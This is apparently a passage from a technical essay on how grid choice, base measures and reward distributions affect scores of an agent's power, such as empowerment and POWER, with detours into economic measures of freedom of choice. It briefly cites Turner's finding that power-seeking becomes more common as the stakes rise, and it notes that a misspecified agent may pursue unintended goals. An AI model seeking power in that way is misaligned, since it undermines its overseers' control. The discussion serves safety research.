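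The grid's position and orientation don't affect the dimension. In the plane, a cell of one grid overlaps at most nine cells of another grid with the same cell size, so the two counts differ by at most a factor of nine. Their logarithms therefore differ by at most log 9, which becomes negligible relative to log(1/ε) as the cells shrink.

Estimates of dimension from a few resolutions can be wrong, though. If the grid starts at the corridor's corner, the corridor has 2, 4, 8 and 16 cells at ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The count doubles at each step, as it would for a line. It begins to quadruple only when the cells are smaller than the corridor's height, rising to 64 at ε = 0.25 and 256 at ε = 0.125. An analyst who stopped at ε = 0.5 would conclude that the corridor was one-dimensional and that the room's lead would keep growing.

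### Thin sets and the direction of the grid

When two sets have the same dimension but no area, the limit can depend on the grid. Suppose one trolley runs on a straight track 1.2 units long, parallel to the x axis, and another runs on a track 1 unit long at 45 degrees to it. A track enters a new cell each time it crosses a grid line, so a track of length ℓ at an angle θ overlaps about

ℓ × (|cos θ| + |sin θ|) / ε

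cells. This is 1.2/ε for the first track and 1.41/ε for the second. The shorter track has the higher score at every fine resolution, for example 141 cells to 120 at ε = 0.01. Turning the grid by 45 degrees changes the counts to about 100 and 170, and the longer track leads. The ranking converges on both grids, but to opposite results.

Multiplying the count by ε gives the sum of the track's horizontal and vertical extents instead of its length. Averaging over all orientations of the grid would fix this, because the result would be 1.27 times the length for every track. The position of the grid can matter too. If the diagonal track passes exactly through the corners of the cells, it crosses two lines at once and overlaps only 0.71/ε cells. Shifting the grid by less than one cell is then enough to reverse the ranking, however fine the grid is.

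A corridor with nonzero height has the same problem until the cells are much smaller than its height. Averaged over all positions of the grid, the 8 by 0.5 corridor overlaps 13.5 cells at ε = 1 if it is parallel to the axes and 17 if it lies at 45 degrees. The count at 45 degrees is 26% higher at ε = 1, 7% higher at ε = 0.1 and 0.9% higher at ε = 0.01.

### Gaps at every scale

The volume limit also fails for sets with gaps too small for any grid to resolve. Suppose an agent on a line can step 1 unit or √2 units in either direction. Given unlimited time, it can reach every position of the form m + k√2, where m and k are integers. These positions are countable, so their total length is zero, but some lie arbitrarily close to any given point. Every cell therefore contains a reachable position, and the agent gets the same count as one that can stop anywhere.

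The rule that counts a cell only if its centre is reachable gives the opposite answer. If the grid starts at zero and the cell widths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the centres are fractions such as 1/4 and 3/8, which the agent can never reach exactly, so the agent's score is zero at every resolution.

Which answer is more useful depends on the agent's goals. If its reward varies continuously, the agent can get as close as it likes to the best point, so it loses almost nothing except time. If its goal is to reach one exact point, almost all such goals are unreachable.

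In other cases the ranking keeps changing as the grid is refined. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and at step t can either move 2⁻ᵗ to the right or wait. In situation C, its motor works only at steps 2–3, 8–15, 32–63 and so on, each block four times as long as the last. In situation D, it works only at the remaining steps, 1, 4–7, 16–31 and so on. With cells of width 2⁻ᵏ, two positions are in different cells if the moves leading to them differ in the first k steps. The agent can therefore reach 2ʷ cells, where w is the number of those k steps at which the motor works.

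| Cell size | Cells from C | Cells from D |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³ | 4 | 2 |
| 2⁻⁷ | 4 | 32 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 1,024 | 32 |
| 2⁻³¹ | 1,024 | 2,097,152 |

As the grid is refined, the higher score keeps switching between the two sets forever, by a larger margin each time. Neither set has a box-counting dimension, because log N(ε)/log(1/ε) keeps oscillating between about 1/3 (the lower box dimension) and about 2/3 (the upper box dimension).

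This case is constructed, and no real mechanism has new structure at ever finer scales. But it shows that a ranking can hold over many successive grids and then reverse. D leads at 21 resolutions in a row, from cell size 2⁻²¹ to 2⁻⁴¹, and C is ahead again at 2⁻⁴³.

### A long horizon or a fine grid

With an unlimited horizon, the result can depend on whether one refines the grid first or lengthens the horizon first. Consider two agents that each start at x = 0 and choose between two actions at every step:

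thirds: next x = x/3 + u, with u = 0 or 2/3

halves: next x = x/2 + u, with u = 0 or 1/2

After n steps, each agent can be at any of 2ⁿ positions. If the cells are small enough to separate these positions, empowerment is n bits for both agents. The table gives empowerment in bits on two fixed grids, which apply only to the final position so that rounding doesn't affect the motion.

| Steps n | Thirds, ε = 1/729 | Halves, ε = 1/729 | Thirds, ε = 1/531,441 | Halves, ε = 1/531,441 |
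|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.51 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 9.51 | 12 | 19.02 |

Each step divides the effect of all earlier choices by 3 for the first agent and by 2 for the second. On cells of width 1/729, which is 3⁻⁶, only the first agent's last six choices make a difference to its reading. The second agent's earlier choices fade more slowly, and after ten steps it can reach all 729 cells. As n grows on a fixed grid of this kind, the scores settle at

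thirds: 0.63 × log₂(1/ε)

halves: log₂(1/ε)

The factor 0.63 is log 2/log 3, the box-counting dimension of the Cantor set. The first agent's possible positions fill in this set as n grows.

So the agents tie at any fixed horizon as the cells shrink, but the second agent scores higher on any fixed fine grid as the horizon grows. If the analyst changes both together, the agents tie while the horizon n is below 0.63 × log₂(1/ε), and the second agent has its full lead once n exceeds log₂(1/ε). The fixed grid is the right model if the cells are the resolution of the agent's sensor and the agent has plenty of time. If the horizon is really fixed and the grid is only there for computation, the agents have equal empowerment.

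### Values under a fixed reward function

Attainable utility depends much less on the grid, provided the reward function stays the same as the cells shrink. If rewards vary gradually, all the points in a small cell are worth nearly the same, so dividing the cell further adds little value.

A general proof comes from Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*. They average the rewards and the transition probabilities over each cell, solve the resulting finite MDP, and give every point the value of its cell. As the cells shrink, the largest error over all states goes to zero under three conditions:

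- The sets of states and actions are compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded.
- The reward is a continuous function of the state and action.
- The distribution of the next state changes continuously with the state and action, in the sense that the average of any continuous function of the next state does.

A deterministic agent meets the last condition if its landing point varies continuously with its state and action. The limit doesn't depend on the shape of the cells or the weighting of points within a cell, because the proof allows any choice of either. Saldi and colleagues also show that the best policy on the grid is nearly optimal in the continuous world once the grid is fine enough. Their theorem is for motion in discrete steps, and Kushner and Dupuis have an earlier result for continuous time.

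Convergence alone doesn't say how fine the grid must be. Chow and Tsitsiklis, in *One-Way Multigrid Algorithms and Their Optimality for a Class of Fixed-Point Problems*, give an error bound under stronger assumptions. States and actions fill unit cubes, and the next state has a probability density. Both this density and the reward are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. If the cells have side ε, then

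largest error ≤ Bε / (1 − γ)²

where B depends only on the Lipschitz constants and the numbers of dimensions. The discount factor γ has such a large effect because the agent can lose a little value to the grid at every step, and with γ near 1 the later losses count almost as much as the first.

The bound is better in worlds that meet a mixing condition. *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) adds the condition that, whatever its current state and action, the agent has at least a fixed chance of being in one particular region of states at the next step. The effects of the starting state then fade quickly, and the error is proportional to ε/(1 − γ).

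In the worst case, high accuracy requires a lot of computation whatever the algorithm. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989) shows this for any method that looks up the reward and the density at points of its choice. If the method looks up too few points, one can construct a second problem with the same values at those points but slightly different densities elsewhere, so that the agent lands in good states more often. The method gives the same answer to both problems, but their true values differ by more than twice the permitted error, so the answer is not accurate enough for at least one of them. With two state variables and two action variables, halving the permitted error requires about 64 times as many lookups.

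### A bound for deterministic motion

This error bound does not apply to the corridor and the room, because the position of an agent that lands exactly where it aims has no probability density. Adding a little noise makes the bound apply, but the density is then very steep. *CORL* (2012), which describes a learning algorithm for continuous states, gives two limits on the grid spacing for a desired accuracy, one of which is 1/(2K), where K is the larger of the Lipschitz constants for the reward and the density. If an agent on a line lands with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, K is at least 24, so the cells can be no wider than about 0.02.

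Saldi and colleagues also give rates that don't require a density, assuming instead that the same action takes nearby states to nearby places. Let L be the most the reward can change per unit of distance, and let κ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If γκ is less than 1, the optimal value changes by at most L/(1 − γκ) per unit of distance. The same formula appears in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024).

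An explicit bound for deterministic motion follows in a few steps. Represent each cell by its centre, and let δ be the greatest distance from a point to the centre of its cell, which is 0.71ε for square cells. Each step on the grid moves the agent from its true landing point to a centre at most δ away. This changes its value by at most δL/(1 − γκ). If e is the largest error at any centre, then

e ≤ γ × ( e + δL/(1 − γκ) )

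Solving for e, and adding the difference between a point and its own centre, gives

largest error ≤ δL / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γκ) )

When κ is 1, steps never move states farther apart, and the denominator is (1 − γ)², as in the bound for motion with a density.

If γκ is 1 or more, the grid values still converge, but possibly very slowly. Suppose each step doubles small differences in position and γ is 0.9. Nearby states soon lead to very different futures, while discounting reduces the weight of these differences by only 10% per step. For bounded rewards, the same reasoning gives an error bound proportional to about ε^0.15, so halving the bound requires cells nearly 100 times smaller. Noise can help. Saldi and colleagues note that the condition on γκ is unnecessary if the whole distribution of the next state, measured by its probabilities, changes at a limited rate as the current state changes.

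### Sharp edges and unbounded floors

A reward with a sharp edge can prevent convergence. Suppose the agent earns 1 for landing above y = 0.25 and nothing otherwise. The top of the corridor is at y = 0.25, so the true value of A is zero. The grid has lines at multiples of ε, and each cell gets the reward at its centre. With ε = 0.2, the corridor overlaps a row whose centre is at 0.3, so the grid gives A a value of 1. The same happens with ε = 0.04, 0.008 and every further division by five. With ε = 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and so on, a grid line runs along the top of the corridor and the value is correctly zero, so the two series of grids have different limits.

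*Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, makes the same point about errors in a model. A small error in the predicted state limits the error in value only if the value function is Lipschitz. A similar problem arises, even if the reward is smooth, when motion changes abruptly with the starting position. For example, if a ball on a ridge rolls left or right depending on a tiny difference in its position, two sides of one cell can lead to different valleys.

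On an unbounded floor, the grid must cover more of the floor as its cells shrink, because a finite grid has to treat everything beyond some distance as one state. In one of Saldi and colleagues' numerical examples, the grids grow from 8 points between −0.75 and 0.75 to 213 points between −4.25 and 4.25, and the values visibly settle. They didn't compute how well the resulting policies perform in the continuous system, because that calculation is intractable.

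*Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2026) uses an error measure that varies with the state, and notes that the expected error may not become small even on finer grids. The paper adds a stability condition that limits how far the system tends to wander, and chooses the size of the covered region separately from the number of cells. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) uses a similar local error measure for unbounded spaces.

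### When a gap between two states is settled

If every grid score is within b of the true score, the grid is certain to rank two states correctly only when their grid scores differ by more than 2b. With a smaller gap, the higher score could be too high by b and the lower one too low by b, which could reverse or erase the difference.

To apply this to the corridor and the room, let the reward be minus the distance from the landing point to a goal at (2.5, 1.4). The corridor's nearest point is 1.15 units from the goal and the room's is 1 unit away, so B is better. On the grid, the agent gets the reward of the best centre among the cells that its landing set overlaps. These centres are at most 0.71ε from the set and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the error bound is 0.71ε and the gap must exceed 1.41ε. The table uses grids with a line through the origin in each direction.

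| Cell size ε | Distance from A's best cell | Distance from B's best cell | Leader and gap | Gap needed | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A by 0.10 | 1.41 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.26 | A by 0.08 | 0.71 | No |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | B by 0.10 | 0.14 | No |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.03 | B by 0.15 | 0.07 | Yes |

The two coarsest grids give the same wrong order. The grid with ε = 0.1 gives the right order, but its gap is too small to establish that order. If two states have exactly the same true value, no grid can determine their order.

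When an agent keeps moving, the test can require a very large number of cells. Suppose a robot moves around a floor 20 metres square, its reward changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and steps never move states farther apart. With γ = 0.95, the bound for deterministic motion is 28ε, so settling a gap of 1 requires cells smaller than 1.8 centimetres, or about 1.3 million of them. With γ = 0.99, it requires cells smaller than 0.7 millimetres, or about 800 million. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error may be much smaller, but the analyst cannot rely on that without a better bound.

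The error bound b must also include any error from stopping the calculation early. Finite MDPs usually have to be solved by iteration, which approaches the exact grid values without reaching them. Chow and Tsitsiklis recommend iterating on a coarse grid only until this error is about as large as the grid's own error, then using the result to start on a finer grid.

The test extends to averages over reward functions if L is replaced by its average over the reward measure. For linear rewards with a random direction, L is always 1, so the corridor's lead of 0.80 over the room is well above the gap of 0.14 required at ε = 0.1. For smooth random rewards, a shorter correlation length makes the rewards steeper, so the cells must be smaller. POWER's factor of (1 − γ)/γ cancels one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound, so when γ is close to 1, POWER can use a coarser grid than average optimal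 value can. The test doesn't work for rewards drawn independently for each cell, because no single bound on their slopes holds as the cells shrink.

Averaging can restore convergence even for goals with sharp edges. Suppose the goal is a disc of radius 1 placed at random on the 20 by 20 floor. The grid can give the wrong result for whether the agent reaches a disc only if the disc's edge passes within 0.71ε of the landing set. Such discs become rarer as the cells shrink, and at ε = 0.1 they can change the corridor's score of 0.060 by at most about 0.004.

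## Comparisons that hold under every measure, and ways to fix one

Some comparisons hold under every measure. Suppose a third state leads to a hall, 8 units long and 3 high, that has the same centre as the corridor and the room and contains both. The hall overlaps at least as many cells as either on any shared grid, and has at least as large an area in any coordinates. Its best point is at least as good under every reward function, so its POWER is at least as high under every reward measure. If the noise depends only on where the agent lands, the hall's empowerment is also at least as high, because an agent there can pick any target that an agent in the corridor or the room can.

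Economists who rank sets of opportunities often assume that extra options never make a set worse. Ryan (2016), in *Essentiality and Convexity in the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, considers only rankings that satisfy this monotonicity condition. The principle is also useful for checking software. If a program gives the room a higher score than the hall, the sampling or the approximation is at fault, since no measure could produce that order.

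The larger set can still get the same score as the smaller one. Adding one isolated point to the room leaves its area at 9, but a reward measure that makes that point the goal would raise the score. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) therefore requires a strictly higher score only when the additional options add a region of positive size.

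All this assumes that the agent lands in one step and stays there, and so collects reward at a single point. An agent that keeps moving collects rewards along a path, so the available paths matter too. Suppose a robot passes one of two checkpoints and stops at one of two docks. Without a key, the first checkpoint leads only to the first dock, and the second only to the second. With the key, the robot can reach either dock from either checkpoint. The robot can reach the same positions after each step with or without the key, and its empowerment over them is 1 bit in every case. But only a robot with the key can collect a reward at the first checkpoint and another at the second dock. Turner and colleagues use a similar case to argue that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment does.

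Most pairs of sets don't nest, and nesting gets rarer as dimensions are added. If two boxes share a centre and their widths along n axes are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that one contains the other is 2^(1−n). That is 50% in two dimensions, 3% in six and 0.05% in twelve.

Reversible motion gives a weaker guarantee that also holds under every reward measure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, Turner and colleagues show that the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. The idea of the proof also works on a continuum, because the agent can always go to the other state first and lose only one step. With k steps between the states, the bound is 1 − γᵏ, or 0.096 for ten steps at γ = 0.99.

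Moving to the state with higher POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to three final options and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER values are 3/4 and 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because the second reaches the two shared options sooner.

### Shuffling rewards in a finite world

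When neither set contains the other, one can compare them by counting how many rearrangements of the rewards favour each. Suppose one state leads to two exits and another leads to three others, and the agent stays at the exit it picks. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five exits. The highest reward is among the three exits in 72 of them and among the two in 48, so the rearrangements favour the state with three exits by three to two, whatever the five rewards are.

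Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this count. It applies when a permutation swaps some states in pairs, leaves the rest alone, and turns every useful option of the weaker state into an option of the stronger one. In the example, the permutation swaps the two-exit state's exits with two of the three-exit state's exits. If a reward measure gives the two-exit state more POWER, applying the same swap to the rewards gives the three-exit state more. Each rearrangement that favours the two-exit state is therefore paired with one that favours the three-exit state, so at least as many rearrangements favour the three-exit state as the two-exit state.

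The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. In his thesis, Turner extends the argument from optimal policies to many other decision procedures. He also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of these procedures' possible settings leads to power-seeking.

### Which swaps to allow on a continuum

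To carry the argument over to a floor, one has to decide which swaps count.

Allowing every one-to-one map is too permissive. Multiplying by 2 matches each point of an interval 1 unit long with one point of an interval 2 units long, so each interval contains a copy of the other and neither ranks higher. The points of the corridor and the room can also be matched one to one. The University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* describes the same difficulty for whole numbers and even numbers. Both sets are infinite and the same size, so their ratio, ∞/∞, has no definite value.

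Suppose instead that a swap must preserve area. The corridor extends beyond the room at each end by a piece 2.5 units long and 0.5 high. Swapping these two pieces with patches of the same shape in the room, just above and below the strip that the two sets share, places the whole corridor inside the room. If a reward function makes the corridor better, applying the same swap to its rewards gives one that makes the room better. No such swap can place the room inside the corridor, because the room has an area of 9 and the corridor has an area of only 4.

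In general, one can cut up a region and fit it inside another exactly when its measure is no larger, ignoring pieces of measure zero, so the base measure determines the result. Recording drag instead of velocity gives the corridor the larger area, so the room fits inside the corridor and the vote reverses.

| Allowed maps | One simple shape fits inside another if | Corridor and room |
|---|---|---|
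| None | it already lies inside | Not comparable |
| Shifts and turns | it fits without cutting or stretching | Not comparable |
| Rearrangements that preserve area | its area is no larger | Room ranks higher |
| Stretching without tearing | its dimension is no higher | Tie |
| All one-to-one maps | it has no more points | Tie |

A continuum also allows infinitely many exchanges, and pairing off infinitely many votes does not establish a majority. The comparison therefore needs a probability distribution over reward functions that the exchanges leave unchanged. Under such a distribution, the room beats the corridor at least three times as often as it loses, because the area of the room outside the corridor (7.5) is three times the area of the corridor outside the room (2.5).

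Independent rewards for every small cell meet this condition, as does a single tiny goal that is equally likely to be anywhere. Linear rewards don't, because swapping patches of a tilted plane produces a function with jumps, which is no longer linear. With linear rewards, most random directions of slope favour the corridor. So the permutation argument favours the larger area only if nearby points are no more likely than distant ones to have similar rewards.

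### Candidates for a natural measure

Because the base measure affects the results so much, analysts should not choose it for convenience. For empowerment, the obvious basis is the error of the agent's real sensors, which anyone can measure. The score then depends on the sensors as well as the agent, so a new camera can reverse the ranking of two states without changing what the agent can do in either.

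The Jeffreys measure, which weights regions by Fisher information, turns any statistical model of the readings into a base measure. Sometimes the model comes from randomness in the system itself. Suppose an agent can set a machine's failure rate anywhere from 0 to 10% in one state, and anywhere from 50 to 65% in another. The second range is wider, 0.15 compared with 0.10, but low rates are easier to tell apart by counting failures. The Jeffreys lengths are 0.64 and 0.30, and an observer who watches 10,000 runs could tell apart about 16 settings in the first range and 7 in the second. Expressing the settings as log-odds instead of rates would not change these figures. The measure does depend on what the observer records. If the state includes a variable that has no effect on the record, every region has measure zero, because the record carries no information about that variable.

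Mechanics has a measure that does not depend on an observer. Liouville's theorem states that, in a frictionless system, the volume of a set of states stays constant as the system moves, when we describe each state by positions and momenta. This volume, the Liouville measure, also removes the conflict between metres and radians, because a sliding joint's distance times its momentum has the same unit as a rotary joint's angle times its angular momentum.

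Liouville's theorem has severe limits for an agent with motors and brakes. For each moving part, friction that removes momentum at a rate of 0.5 per second shrinks the volume to 0.7% of its starting value in ten seconds. Even without friction, the motion preserves volume weighted by any function of energy, so the theorem doesn't single out one measure. Suppose one region has a volume of 4 and an energy near 2, and another has a volume of 1 and an energy near 0. Weighting by exp(−energy) gives 0.54 and 1, which reverses their order. The theorem also concerns many starting states under one sequence of forces, whereas a reachable set comes from one starting state under many sequences. The agent is at rest after it lands in the corridor or the room, so both sets contain only states with zero momentum and have a Liouville measure of zero.

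For POWER, one could draw the reward functions from tasks that people care about. Turner's thesis interprets this choice through a game in which a person tells the agent its objective only after the agent has begun to act. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives, and the reward measure gives the probability that each objective is the real one. This is the best justified choice if the score is meant to measure how useful a state is. It is less suitable for detecting dangerous capabilities, because an agent with a badly specified reward may pursue goals that are not among the chosen tasks.

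### Measuring freedom of choice

Philosophers and economists also have to choose a measure when they ask how much freedom a person has. Carter (1993), in *The measurement of freedom*, argues that freedom has a value apart from the value of particular options, so a measure that weights options by their value misses part of what it should measure. He identifies actions by where and when they happen, and considers which of them a person can physically perform together.

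Actions can be divided indefinitely. Raising a hand is one action, or a separate action for each height at which the hand could stop. If we use physical space as the base measure and divide it into ever smaller cells, the counts grow without limit but their ratios converge, as for the corridor and the room. If we also divide time and count combinations of actions, the ratios can grow without limit too. An agent that could be anywhere in its region at each of m moments would have (9/4)ᵐ times as many combinations in the room as in the corridor. That ratio is 2.25 for one moment and over 3,000 for ten, so only the ranking stays the same.

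Economists have tried to derive a ranking from axioms instead. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three. All sets with one option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their order. For finite sets, only ranking by the number of options satisfies all three, because any two sets can be built up one option at a time. This argument doesn't extend to intervals, because adding single options never turns an interval into a longer one. Fayard and colleagues object to counting even for finite sets, because ten ways of walking to work would then offer more freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling.

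Volume has an axiomatic defence too. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, shows that only the ranking by volume satisfies three axioms for linear budget sets, which contain everything a person can afford at fixed prices. The axioms are Symmetry (exchanging two goods doesn't change the amount of freedom), Monotonicity (larger sets offer more freedom) and Invariance of Scaling Effects (changing the unit of a good doesn't change the ranking).

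Applied to boxes with a corner at the origin, the same axioms rank the corridor and the room in a few steps:

1. By Symmetry, a box 8 long and 2 high offers as much freedom as one 2 long and 8 high.
2. Make the unit for height four times as large. By Invariance of Scaling Effects, the boxes still tie, and they now measure 8 by 0.5 and 2 by 2.
3. The room contains a 2 by 2 square, so by Monotonicity it offers more freedom than the corridor.

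The theorem depends mostly on Symmetry, which rules out either direction mattering more than the other. Fayard and colleagues reject Symmetry for people who value one good more highly. The perimeter satisfies Symmetry and Monotonicity but fails Invariance of Scaling Effects. The theorem also doesn't determine which coordinates to use. Quantities that have a price per unit are natural coordinates for a shopper, and taking their logarithms would bend the budget line, so the theorem would no longer apply to the set. A robot's designer has no comparable reason to record velocity rather than drag.

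Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes "one and a half" of Xu's axioms. He measures freedom by the distance from the origin to the budget limit along a chosen ray, so his method requires choosing a ray instead of a measure. If one budget buys at most 8 units of x or 0.5 of y, and another buys at most 3 of either, the distances along the diagonal are 0.67 and 2.12, so the second budget offers more freedom. Along a ray with ten units of x for each unit of y, the distances are 3.09 and 2.74, so the first offers more.

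Axioms narrow the choice of score less when the sets are not limited to linear budgets. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, consider all closed and bounded sets of non-negative quantities, and find that different groups of plausible axioms lead to different kinds of scores. Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, characterise the volume ranking for finite unions of convex sets. They call some of the conditions that would justify it as a ranking of freedom "quite unusual", and suggest that this may explain why welfare economists have ignored it.

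Their proof relies on a theorem about valuations, which are sizes that add up when one joins sets and subtracts the overlap. A related result, Hadwiger's theorem, shows how much the geometry leaves open. In the plane, every continuous valuation of convex sets that ignores position and orientation has the form

a × area + b × perimeter + c

The score for arriving within a tolerance r has this form, with a = 1, b = r and c = πr². Singling out area requires the further assumption that flat sets have size zero, which already presupposes that an endless line offers less than a coin-sized region. Ignoring orientation is reasonable on a floor but has no clear meaning when one axis is position and the other is velocity.

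Fayard and colleagues weight each unit of volume by how much the person values it, instead of using a neutral measure. They count every combination of two goods that contains no more of either good than some available option does. In their example, the value v of a combination is the sum of its two quantities, and they compare three sets. The first contains everything up to (10, 3). The second is a staircase with eight corners from (1, 8) to (8, 1). The third contains everything up to (2, 10) or (5, 5).

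| Weight per unit of area | Box | Staircase | Two-corner set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain area) | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

Each set ranks first under at least one weight. A higher power of v favours sets with a few excellent options over sets with many moderate ones, and the paper leaves the choice of weight to the person whose freedom is at issue.

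### Reporting a power score

Since no measure suits every purpose, a published score should come with the choices behind it and a test of how much they matter. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. State the coordinates and their units, the horizon, the limits on actions, the size of the noise and where it enters, and the reward measure with the scale of its rewards.
2. Find the pairs of states that inclusion settles.
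3. Recompute the scores on grids at least four times finer and coarser, with the grid lines shifted by half a cell. Halve and double the noise, change the unit of each coordinate separately, and try a second plausible reward measure.
4. After each change, report the share of pairs whose order reverses, and count ties separately.
5. Repeat the original calculation with new random samples. Reversals that also occur there come from sampling, not from the choice of measure.

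With 1,000 states there are 499,500 pairs, but a random sample of 10,000 gives the share to within about one percentage point.

This example adds two states to the corridor, the room and the hall, making five states and ten pairs. One new state leads to a passage 6 units long and 1 high, and the other to a closet 2 long and 1 high, both with the same centre as before. The table compares other scores with the ranking by area, using grids that start at the corner of each set.

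| Score | Ranking, highest first | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Hall, room, passage, corridor, closet | – |
| Cells, ε = 0.5 | Hall, room, passage, corridor, closet | 0 |
| Cells, ε = 1 | Hall, room, corridor, passage, closet | 1 |
| Cells, ε = 1.8 | Hall, corridor, room and passage tied, closet | 2, plus 1 tie |
| Area, with drag for x | Hall, passage, corridor, room, closet | 2 |
| Linear rewards | Hall, corridor, passage, room, closet | 3 |
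| Linear rewards, unit for y a tenth as long | Hall, room, passage, corridor, closet | 0 |

Inclusion settles six of the ten pairs, so those can't reverse under any of these scores. Linear rewards reverse three of the other four. That is 30% of all pairs, the highest share in the table, but 75% of the unsettled ones. Analysts should therefore report the share for the unsettled pairs too, because adding states whose reachable sets nest can make any score look stable. The corridor stays ahead of the closet in every row, but a reward measure that places every goal 0.4 units above the centre would put the closet ahead.
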